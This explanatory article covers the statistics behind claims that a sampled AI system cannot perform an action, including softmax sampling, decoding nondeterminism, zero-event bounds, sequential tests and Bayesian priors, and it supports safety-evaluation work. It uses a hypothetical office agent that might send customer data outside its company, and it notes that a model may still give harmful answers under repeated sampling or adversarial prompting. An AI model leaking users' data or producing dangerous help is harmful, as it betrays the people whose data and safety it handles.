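# How many trials justify claiming that an AI system cannot perform an action

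## What does it mean to say that a sampled AI system cannot do something?

A large language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, usually picking each piece by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same input can end differently. The same is true of many AI products built on these models, including agents that send email, edit files and browse the web for a user.

Developers and regulators still need to say what these systems will not do. A company may want to state that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon, or that its agent cannot leak private files. The usual evidence is that testers ran the system many times and the action never occurred. This result puts an upper bound on how often the action is likely to happen, but it doesn't show that the action is impossible. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs, how the testers chose them,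 and what "cannot" means in the claim.

The *event* is the action or output in question. A neutral word avoids confusion, since safety testers tend to call the event a failure and capability testers a success. A *trial* is one run of the system, scored for whether the event occurred. The *rate*, p, is the probability that the event occurs in one trial under stated conditions. A *clean record* is a series of n trials in which nobody observed the event.

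A hypothetical office agent reads a company's mailbox and customer database, drafts replies and sends them. It must not send customer data outside the company. Testers write 60 scenarios, including one where a supplier asks for a list of recent buyers and another where an employee wants a spreadsheet forwarded to a private address. They run each scenario 10 times, from the incoming message to the agent's last action, and check the logs. No customer data leaves the company in any of the 600 runs. The event is the agent sending customer data to an outside recipient, and a trial is a whole run, which may contain dozens of model responses. Whether the company may now say that its agent "cannot" leak customer data depends first on how the model produces its actions.

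### How a language model draws its output

A model works with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score s(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q(v)=\frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. At temperature 0.5 the probability of c drops to about 0.002, and at 0.2 to about 3 in 10 million. The program draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the text, computes new scores, and repeats until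 it draws a stop token or reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as outputs get longer. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 7 in 10 billion. But the event being tested for is almost never one particular text. A leak, for example, can be worded in many ways, and its rate on a given input is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as leaks. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, picture the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and outputs of 200 tokens, the tree has 10<sup>1000</sup> leaves, which is too many to add up, so testers sample instead.

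The exponential function is positive everywhere, so softmax gives every token some probability, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. In theory, a model that samples from the full softmax can therefore produce any text in response to any prompt, although on a real machine a small enough probability rounds to zero. Nazeri and colleagues accordingly describe the probability of harmful output, even from a model trained to avoid it, as "rarely exactly zero". This very weak sense of "possible" includes texts with a probability of 10<sup>-600</sup>, which will never appear in practice. Still, anyone who claims a true zero must identify something that reduces the probability to zero.

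### Where the probability is exactly zero

Many systems remove some candidate tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (here p is a setting, not the rate). In the toy example at temperature 1, top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps a and b and gives c a probability of exactly zero. A threshold of 0.97 keeps c as well. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes min-p sampling, which keeps tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, and epsilon sampling, which keeps tokens above a fixed probability.

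Trimming can remove ordinary words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the prompt "My name", so a threshold of 0.95 cuts everything else, including "was". Trimming deletes particular tokens at a particular point in a text rather than a whole kind of behaviour, so the event has probability zero only if every route to it passes through a deleted token. A leak has many possible wordings and first steps, so nobody can check whether every route is blocked.

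A grammar mask gives a stronger guarantee, because the developer specifies which outputs are valid and the software sets the probability of every other continuation to zero before the draw. Ji and colleagues treat such rules as hard constraints, like top-k, that are useful for "excluding invalid continuations". If the office agent can only fill the recipient field of an email from a list of internal addresses, no draw will put an outside address there, whatever the prompt. The mask covers only that field, so customer data could still leave through a shared link or a calendar invitation.

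Withholding a necessary tool or permission from the agent is better still. If its account lacks permission to send anything outside the company, the model may generate the command, but nothing will happen. The claim that the agent cannot do this then depends on whether the barrier works as its builders describe, and no longer on token probabilities.

The remaining case is greedy decoding, often called "temperature zero", where the program takes the highest-scoring token at every step. A fixed input then always yields the same output, and every other output has probability zero, so in theory one trial is enough to show what the system does with that input.

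In practice the same input can still give different outputs, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out about commercial model services. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that the arithmetic can be repeatable for a given batch and still differ between batches, and that fixing the seed of the random number generator does not prevent this. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), when the two top scores are nearly equal, the tiny difference can change which token is chosen, and the text diverges from there.

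*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which greedy decoding gave different outputs for the same prompt. The prompt was run through the model Qwen3-8B in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. The output in the batch of 8 diverged from the others at token 58. With only one prompt, the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. Operators can switch on repeatable computation, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent. A simpler reason not to rely on greedy tests is that they describe the product only if it also decodes greedily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models with almost no harmful greedy answers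 do give harmful ones under repeated sampling.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says that the office agent cannot leak customer data may mean that the probability is exactly zero. Supporting that claim requires an argument based on how the system is built. The argument must identify a mask, a missing tool or a missing permission that prevents leaks, and give reasons to think that it covers every route. Clean trials add very little support, because an agent that leaked data in one run out of 100,000 would still produce 600 clean runs more than 99 percent of the time.

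More often, testing can support the claim that the rate is below a stated limit under stated conditions. This requires trials under those conditions, a reliable way of scoring them, and a statistical bound. If the action never occurs in n trials, the bound is roughly 3/n at 95 percent confidence. If the 600 runs were independent draws from the agent's real work, they would support a limit of about one leak in 200 task runs. The limit applies only under the tested conditions, including the sampling settings. Nazeri and colleagues tested one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Testing only at 0.7 would have found no harmful outputs, but that result would not have applied to a user who raised the temperature.

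In a third sense, a system "cannot" do something if the event fails to occur even under the best elicitation that anyone will realistically apply. *Elicitation* means trying to get the system to do it, through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of what an argument for this kind of claim would have to contain. It dealt with catastrophic risk, and its version of the claim was that AI systems are incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting".

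The argument rests on several premises. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could bring about the outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. The system fails these tasks even after training aimed at them, for instance on human demonstrations. Developers must also show that such training reliably brings out abilities the system has, that the system will stay incapable as it learns or changes during use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues single out this last premise as hard to justify, because outsiders will build supporting software around the model that the team never thought of. None of these premises is about the number of trials, so even ten thousand runs with a poor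 prompt would not help establish them.

Even in ordinary cases, a claim that a system cannot do something can be true in one sense and false in another. The office agent can leak data because it can read the database and write emails. If someone removed its instructions and asked for the spreadsheet, it would probably send it. The company's claim must therefore be about a rate or a barrier. A claim that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon usually has to be about elicitation, because a model that refuses most of the time still has the knowledge.

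### One prompt, many prompts and the worst prompt

"The rate" is itself ambiguous, because the random draw is only one source of variation and the input is another. Write p(x) for the probability of the event on a fixed prompt x. For the office agent, x would be a whole scenario, and the 10 runs of a scenario are evidence about its p(x). A *prompt distribution* D is a stated source from which test inputs come, such as the messages that the company's staff receive in a month. The rate over that distribution is the average

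$$p_D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\,p(x)\,]$$

and the highest rate over all prompts is the maximum of p(x) over everything that anyone could type.

An agent's average leak rate across messages can be very different from its highest rate for any one message. Suppose one incoming message in 1,000 is of a kind that makes the agent leak data half the time, and the rest never do. The average rate is one in 2,000, but the highest is at least one half, and an attacker who knows how to write such messages will care only about the highest rate. A test of 60 scenarios drawn at random from the company's mail would miss the bad kind about 94 percent of the time, however often the testers repeated each scenario.

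Published evaluations have mostly varied the prompts. Angell and colleagues object that such tests draw only one or a few outputs per prompt and so miss events that are rare on any given prompt. Nazeri and colleagues make the same objection to earlier estimates. Both groups fix the prompt and measure p(x). But Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low p(x) for one wording is weak evidence about p(x) for another.

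### Can some input produce any output?

The highest rate over all prompts would be easy to state if, for every possible output, some input could elicit it. Mathematicians call a function with this property *surjective*. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are almost always surjective when treated as functions from input vectors of numbers to output vectors.

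The proof starts with a typical layer, which rescales a vector x to a bounded size, computes a function f of the rescaled vector, and adds the result to x. To produce a target y, x must equal y minus the added term. The added term is bounded because the rescaled vector is, so the map from x to y minus the added term sends a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves some point unchanged, and that point is the required input. The layer is therefore surjective, meaning it can produce any output, and so is a network built by stacking such layers. In a demonstration on GPT-2, Jiang and Haghtalab searched for input vectors that would yield sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and recovered a 37-word sentence.

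The theorem assumes control over the input vectors themselves, whereas a user types tokens, which correspond to a finite set of vectors. It therefore does not show that some prompt will make any chatbot produce anything. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this limit. They also prove that the property fails when the network's output vector becomes its next input, because two successive outputs are then always within a fixed distance of each other.

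They also distinguish surjectivity from the point about softmax. Softmax gives every output a tiny probability on every prompt, but only surjectivity would push the highest rate towards one, because it would mean that each output has some input that makes it nearly certain.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) gives a contrasting result for greedy decoding. A network with finite numerical precision can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only finitely many distinct outputs. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so past some length almost all texts are unreachable. In the paper's experiments, models reproduced target strings almost perfectly up to a critical length and then failed abruptly.

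Their introduction extends the conclusion to every "inference strategy", which is too strong for sampling. If greedy decoding never yields a text, then at some step another token scores at least as high as the one required. This caps the text's probability at 50 percent, but the probability could still be far above zero. Nearly all the unreachable texts are also long arbitrary strings, while the office agent needs only one short command to leak a file.

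Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, come closest to claiming that a language model can do anything. They found a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model correctly execute all 1,857 rules of a simple machine that can run any algorithm, given unlimited room to write. They attribute a language model's failures to the prompt rather than to any computational limit of the model. But they also proved the same result for untrained, randomly initialised networks, once a separately trained encoder and decoder translated the symbols. Because untrained networks also meet this standard of ability, it cannot distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The result is still a reason not to argue from a model's architecture that it could never perform some computation.

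In practice, a prompt matters only if someone can find it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a text prompt of reasonable length makes a transformer give a chosen answer is NP-complete, even for a single question and greedy decoding. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in a feasible time, so testers have no feasible general way to compute the highest rate any prompt can produce. If they find a prompt that works, its rate is a lower bound on that maximum, but a failed search doesn't rule out a higher rate. The hardness result also gives the company little assurance, because it concerns the worst case and, as Jiang and Haghtalab note, an attacker needs to succeed only on some instances.

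## What can be concluded when the action never occurs in n trials?

If the action never occurs in n trials, some prompt may still trigger it, but the result puts an upper limit on the action's average rate over the source from which the testers drew their trials. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge (the person or program that scores each trial) makes no mistakes. The office agent's 600 runs aren't quite independent because they repeat scenarios, but they are adequate for illustrating the arithmetic.

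### From a clean record to an upper bound

If an action has probability p in each trial, the probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An agent that leaks data in 1 percent of its runs would have about a 0.24 percent chance of completing 600 runs without a leak, while one that leaks in 0.1 percent of its runs would have about a 55 percent chance. So 600 clean runs are strong evidence against a leak rate of 1 percent but are consistent with a rate of 0.1 percent.

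To get a bound, the tester picks a small probability α, usually 0.05, and finds the rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

$$(1-p)^n=\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

This p<sub>U</sub> is the *zero-event bound* at confidence level 1 − α. With α = 0.05, any higher rate would produce zero events in n trials less than 5 percent of the time. For 600 trials, the bound is 0.00498, which is the limit of one leak in 200 runs mentioned earlier.

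Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost life or limb to a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation works well above about 30 trials, and even at 20 trials it gives 15 percent, compared with 14 percent from the exact formula.

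Both formulas are the zero-event case of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If x events occur in n trials, the one-sided upper limit is the value of p that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=\alpha$$

The left side is the probability of seeing x events or fewer. When x = 0, it has only one term, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians call the interval "exact" because its coverage is guaranteed to be at least the stated confidence level. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason.

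The usual textbook approximation, the observed proportion plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when the action never occurs. The proportion and the standard error are then both zero, so the estimated rate is 0 percent, plus or minus 0. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events, and that such studies often omit the interval.

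### How many clean trials a given limit requires

Solving the same equation for n gives ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole trial.

| Limit on the rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

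Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about one and a half times as many trials, but making the upper limit on the action's probability ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 prompts for a 1 percent limit, and also calculates how well a clean result distinguishes between two specific rates. The example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5 percent as it is if the rate is 1 percent, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so a developer who had halved a rate of 1 in 1,000 could hardly tell from such a test.

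### What the 95 percent refers to

Of all the 95 percent bounds that testers might have computed by this method, 95 percent will lie above the true rate (Littlewood and Wright, 1997, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*). The rate is fixed but unknown, and the bound varies from test to test. A 95 percent bound of 1 percent therefore does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 1 percent.

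To see the difference, suppose a company builds many agents, and every one of them leaks data in exactly 1.1 percent of its runs. If the company tests each agent in 299 trials, about 4 percent of the agents will have a clean record. The company then announces, with 95 percent confidence, that each of those agents has a leak rate below 1 percent, and it is wrong every time. The procedure still meets its 95 percent confidence level, because the company makes this false claim about fewer than one in twenty of the agents it tests. But it would be wrong to say that an agent with a clean record had a 95 percent chance of a leak rate below 1 percent. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test.

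The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series of operations has a higher upper limit than a large one without being more dangerous. Likewise, two AI systems that never performed the action in testing can't be ranked by their bounds.

The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as a safe substitute for the true rate. Littlewood and Wright discuss a system with a 99 percent bound of 1 in 1,000 and call it "dangerously misleading" to plan as if that were the true rate. If the true rate is above the bound, the bound doesn't limit how far above it could be.

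### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits α equally between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit then uses α/2, so at 95 percent confidence the rule of three's 3/n becomes 3.7/n. For 600 trials in which the action never occurs, the upper limit rises from 0.50 percent to 0.61 percent.

When the action never occurs, the lower limit of a two-sided interval is zero, which can't exceed the true rate, so the half of α reserved for that error goes unused. A tester who only wants to claim that the rate is low can use a one-sided bound if they planned to do so from the start. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided formula at 99 percent confidence, which gives an upper limit of about 5.3/n, whereas a one-sided bound would give 4.6/n. Because two reports of the same result can give different limits, readers need to know which kind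 of bound each one used.

### When one or two events occur

The upper limit can still be calculated if the action occurs. At 95 percent confidence, the one-sided limit is about 4.7/n after one event and 6.3/n after two. If the office agent had leaked data once in its 600 runs, the limit would have been 0.79 percent instead of 0.50 percent. With two leaks, it would have been 1.05 percent.

The upper limit jumps each time the action occurs and falls gradually between occurrences. Nazeri and colleagues count these jumps among the drawbacks of the Clopper-Pearson interval, but they are unavoidable when the evidence is a few rare events. A limit based on trials in which the action never occurred is therefore fragile, because a single occurrence in one more trial could have raised it by more than half.

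If the action occurs even once, the claim that the system cannot perform it is false. One confirmed leak proves that leaks are possible, even if the rate is still under the company's limit.

### Good systems that fail the test

Besides passing a bad system, the test can fail a good one. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The trials must provide enough evidence to reject the starting assumption that the rate is at or above a safety threshold p<sub>0</sub>. The *power* of such a test is the chance that a system whose rate is below the threshold will pass.

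A zero-event test has poor power. If the true rate is a fraction f of the limit, the chance of seeing no events, and so passing, is roughly α<sup>f</sup>. With α = 0.05, a system at half the limit passes about 22 percent of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes only about 74 percent.

The remedy is to plan a longer test that allows a few events. *Assessing Product Reliability*, in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a table of factors for planning such tests. The table is meant for machines that break down at a constant rate, but the same factors work for rare events in separate trials. The tester divides the factor by the limit to get the number of trials. At 95 percent confidence, the factor is 3.00 if no events are allowed, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 9.15 for four. The table below gives exact figures for a limit of 1 percent.

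| Events allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |

In every row, a system with a true rate of 1 percent passes at most 5 percent of the time. The extra trials in the longer tests only make good systems more likely to pass. NIST describes the short tests as less "fair" to the supplier and recommends raising the number of allowed events until the test becomes impractically long.

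To plan a test, the developer needs a guess at the true rate as well as a limit. If the developer believes that the agent leaks in about 1 run in 1,000 and wants to show that it leaks in fewer than 1 in 100, allowing one or two events is enough. If the believed rate is 1 in 200, the test needs well over a thousand trials, and improving the agent first may take less effort. For catastrophic events, it may be unacceptable to allow any, since one occurrence would rule the agent out whatever the bound. The developer must then use the zero-event test and accept its low power.

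### When testers may stop

All these figures assume that the testers fixed the number of trials and the number of allowed events in advance. Some departures from this plan don't make a false pass more likely. For example, the testers can stop a zero-event test as soon as an event occurs, because the system has already failed, although they then learn less about how high the event rate is.

Discarding failed attempts and starting again makes a zero-event test easier to pass. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt. If its testers restart after each failure, the chance that it passes by the tenth attempt is 40 percent. Littlewood and Wright observe that any system will eventually pass under this rule, even if nobody repairs a fault. If the report mentions only the last attempt, readers cannot tell it from a report of a system that passed the first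 time.

Extending a failed test is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the testers planned 299 trials with no events allowed, saw one event, and continued to 473 because the table allows one event at that length. A system at the 1 percent limit can now pass with no events in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

Developers who find a leak will usually fix it, which makes the question harder. Littlewood and Wright encountered this problem in the assessment of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The power company had offered to show that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations that call for a shutdown). Handling 4,603 simulated demands without a failure would support that claim with 99 percent confidence. If a failure occurred, the engineers would have to repair the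 fault, and one proposal was to restart the same test with the repaired software. Supporters thought this was cautious because the demands handled before the failure did not count in the software's favor.

Littlewood and Wright showed that the proposal can be too lenient, because it also ignores the failure. Their alternative counts every demand and every failure so far. With one failure, the total must reach about 6,635 demands. If the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without a failure, which is more than the original test required. The second test is shorter than the first only if the first failure comes after demand 2,033. They also considered a requirement stated as the chance of getting through a given number of future demands without a failure, for which the second test is longer than the first however late the failure came.

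Littlewood and Wright's calculation is Bayesian, with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. The totals are almost identical to the classical ones, but using them as a series of classical tests would run into the problem with extensions described above. The model also assumes that the repair did not change the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption because nobody knows how much the removed fault had contributed to that rate. They admit that their model does not allow for a repair that makes the system worse.

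Further training to remove one behaviour from a language model can alter others. If the developers think the patched model is effectively a new system, trials of the earlier version are poor evidence either way, and the patched model needs a full test of its own. The developers can still keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5 percent by allowing a 2.5 percent risk for the first version and halving it for each later one. To support an upper limit of 1 percent on the action's rate, the first three versions then need 368, 437 and 505 trials without the action.

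In a purely Bayesian analysis, by contrast, the conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes stopping rules for language-model evaluations, relies on this *stopping rule principle*. The principle does not justify restarting a test, because restarting discards data. The paper also warns that its stopping decisions can be wrong if the model changes during the evaluation or if testers choose later items based on earlier results.

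### Tests that check after every trial

Testers can also use a method that allows for repeated checking from the start. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that is meant to hold at every number of trials at once, so that testers may stop whenever they like. The rate should stay within

$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

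of the observed proportion, where δ is the permitted chance of error. For rare events this is very wasteful. With δ = 0.05, 600 clean trials give an upper limit of about 7 percent, where the zero-event bound is 0.5 percent. Getting down to 1 percent would take roughly 32,000 clean trials. Most of the loss comes from the type of formula, which allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would show. An event that almost never happens varies far less.

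The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is much better suited to the problem. The tester names an unacceptable rate p<sub>0</sub> and a lower rate p<sub>1</sub> that a good system might have. After n trials with k events, the tester computes how much better p<sub>1</sub> explains the results than p<sub>0</sub> does:

$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

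If p<sub>0</sub> is 1 percent and p<sub>1</sub> is 0.1 percent, each clean trial multiplies Λ by about 1.009 and each event divides it by 10. The tester stops and concludes that the rate is below 1 percent if Λ reaches 20, and gives up if Λ falls to 0.1. If the true rate is 1 percent or more, the chance that Λ reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the tester checks.

In this example, a system with no events passes after 332 trials. One event during those trials delays the pass to trial 587, and two events within the first 256 trials end the test. A system with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes about 96 percent of the time, after an average of about 410 trials. The nearest fixed test in the table above allows two events, passes such a system 97 percent of the time, and always takes 628 trials.

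That saving of about a third is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed one with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Sequential testing saves trials only compared with the longer fixed tests that give good systems a fair chance of passing. It can't shorten the zero-event test, because a system at the 1 percent limit produces 298 trials without the action slightly more than 5 percent of the time, so no valid 95 percent procedure can pass a system on fewer than 299.

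It also depends on a sensible choice of p<sub>1</sub>. If the system in the example had a true rate of 0.5 percent, which is still under the limit, it would pass only about 35 percent of the time. *Sequential Tests for Exponential Populations and Poisson Processes* (Haggstrom, 1979) gives approximations and tables for the average length of such tests and their chance of passing a system when events are counted over running time instead of separate trials.

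### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one capability. Suppose a developer checks a model for 20 dangerous capabilities, with 299 independent trials and a 1 percent limit for each, and reports a rate "below 1 percent" for every capability that never appears in its trials. If all 20 true rates were exactly 1 percent, the chance of at least one false report would be 64 percent.

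Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for testing several capabilities. The *Bonferroni correction* divides α by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities, each test must reach 99.75 percent confidence, which takes 597 trials without the action instead of 299. The number of trials per capability grows slowly after that, reaching 757 for 100 capabilities. The correction works even if the results are related, for instance because several capabilities depend on the same skill.

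The *Simes correction* is less demanding but assumes more about how the results are related. Each of the m capabilities has a p-value. If the action never occurred in n trials, this is (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, the chance of that result if the true rate equals the limit p<sub>0</sub>. The test passes if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m. Passing shows only that at least one capability is below its limit, which is of little use to a developer who wants to show that all of them are. Hochberg's procedure, which builds on the Simes correction, can show which individual capabilities are below their limits.

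A developer who makes the single claim that all 20 rates are below their limits, and drops it if any test fails, needs no correction for multiple tests. If any rate is at or above its limit, that capability's test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, so the whole claim does too. But if each test requires zero events, good models will almost never pass all 20. With every rate at a tenth of its limit, the chance of passing them all is about 0.25 percent. Allowing up to four events in 913 trials for each capability raises that chance to about 95 percent.

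## Can any number of clean trials justify the word "never"?

More clean trials lower the upper limit on the rate, but no finite number brings it to zero. If an event has a rate of 1 in 100n, then n trials will all be clean about 99 percent of the time, so even a million clean runs would fit a leak rate of 1 in 100 million. Saying "never" requires a premise that doesn't come from the trials, which can be a judgement about how plausible a rate of exactly zero was before testing or an argument about how the system works.

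### How the prior decides the answer

Bayes' rule combines a prior judgement with test results. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Let π be the prior probability that the rate is exactly zero. A system with a rate of zero always produces a clean record, so

$$P(\text{never}\mid n\text{ clean trials})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n]}$$

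The expectation is the average probability of a clean record over the rates that the assessor considers plausible if the rate is above zero.

In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the *rule of succession* from a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Under this rule, if an event has occurred k times in n trials, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 600 clean runs, the office agent therefore has a 1 in 602 chance of leaking data in the next run. The chance that the next 600 runs are all clean is only about 50 percent, and the chance of a clean record falls towards zero as the number of future runs grows. The prior is continuous, so it puts no probability on any single rate, including exactly zero. This means π is zero and stays zero however many clean runs follow.

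Such priors violate *Cromwell's rule*, which is to give a prior probability of 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. An assessor who starts with π = 0 will never conclude that the event is impossible, however many clean trials they see, and one who starts with π = 1 would have to dismiss a confirmed leak.

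Suppose, then, that the assessor puts half the prior on a rate of exactly zero. The result depends on where the other half goes.

| Where the other half of the prior lies | Probability of "never" after 600 clean runs | After 60,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| Spread evenly over the powers of ten from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 | 67% | 86% |
| All at 1 in 10,000 | 51.5% | 99.8% |
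| All at 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 51.5% |

The 99.8 percent in the first row comes mostly from the prior. An even spread puts 99 percent of the non-zero probability on failure rates above 1 percent. The clean runs rule out nearly all of these rates, and the prior gave almost no probability to the small positive rates that could also explain the result. An assessor who thinks that leaks would be rare if they were possible at all learns very little from the same 600 runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent caution of the even spread "deceptive". It looks pessimistic before testing because it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, but that same assumption means a few clean trials produce great confidence.

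### The probability of perfection

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have tried to base π on evidence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. The evidence for perfection would include a very simple design, a formal specification that captures the safety requirements, a proof that the software meets the specification, and failure-free tests. They consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for such software.

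Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly call it perfect, so it had to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. The failure rates of two complex systems can't simply be multiplied, because a demand that makes one fail is more likely to make the other fail. But whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from demand to demand. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the chance of the whole system failing on a demand is at most the main system's failure rate times the probability that the backup is imperfect, if both numbers are known. This holds even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 100 chance of imperfection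 and an extra 1 in 100,000 for causes that make both systems fail, the total is about 2 in 100,000.

The office agent could have a similar backup, such as a simple filter that blocks customer data in outgoing mail. If the agent tries to send customer data in 1 run out of 200 and the filter has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability of a leak in any given run is at most 1 in 20,000. The company shouldn't expect one leak in every 20,000 runs, because there is a 99 percent chance that the filter never lets anything through and a 1 percent chance that it is imperfect and leaks occur as often as once in 200 runs.

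Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a probability of perfection holds for any length of use. To be 90 percent sure that a system will get through 10,000 demands without a failure, an assessor could show that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. A 90 percent probability of perfection gives the same assurance, whether over 10,000 demands or 10 million. But users will also want to know how bad the system could be if it is imperfect, and clean operation helps to answer that.

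### What clean operation adds

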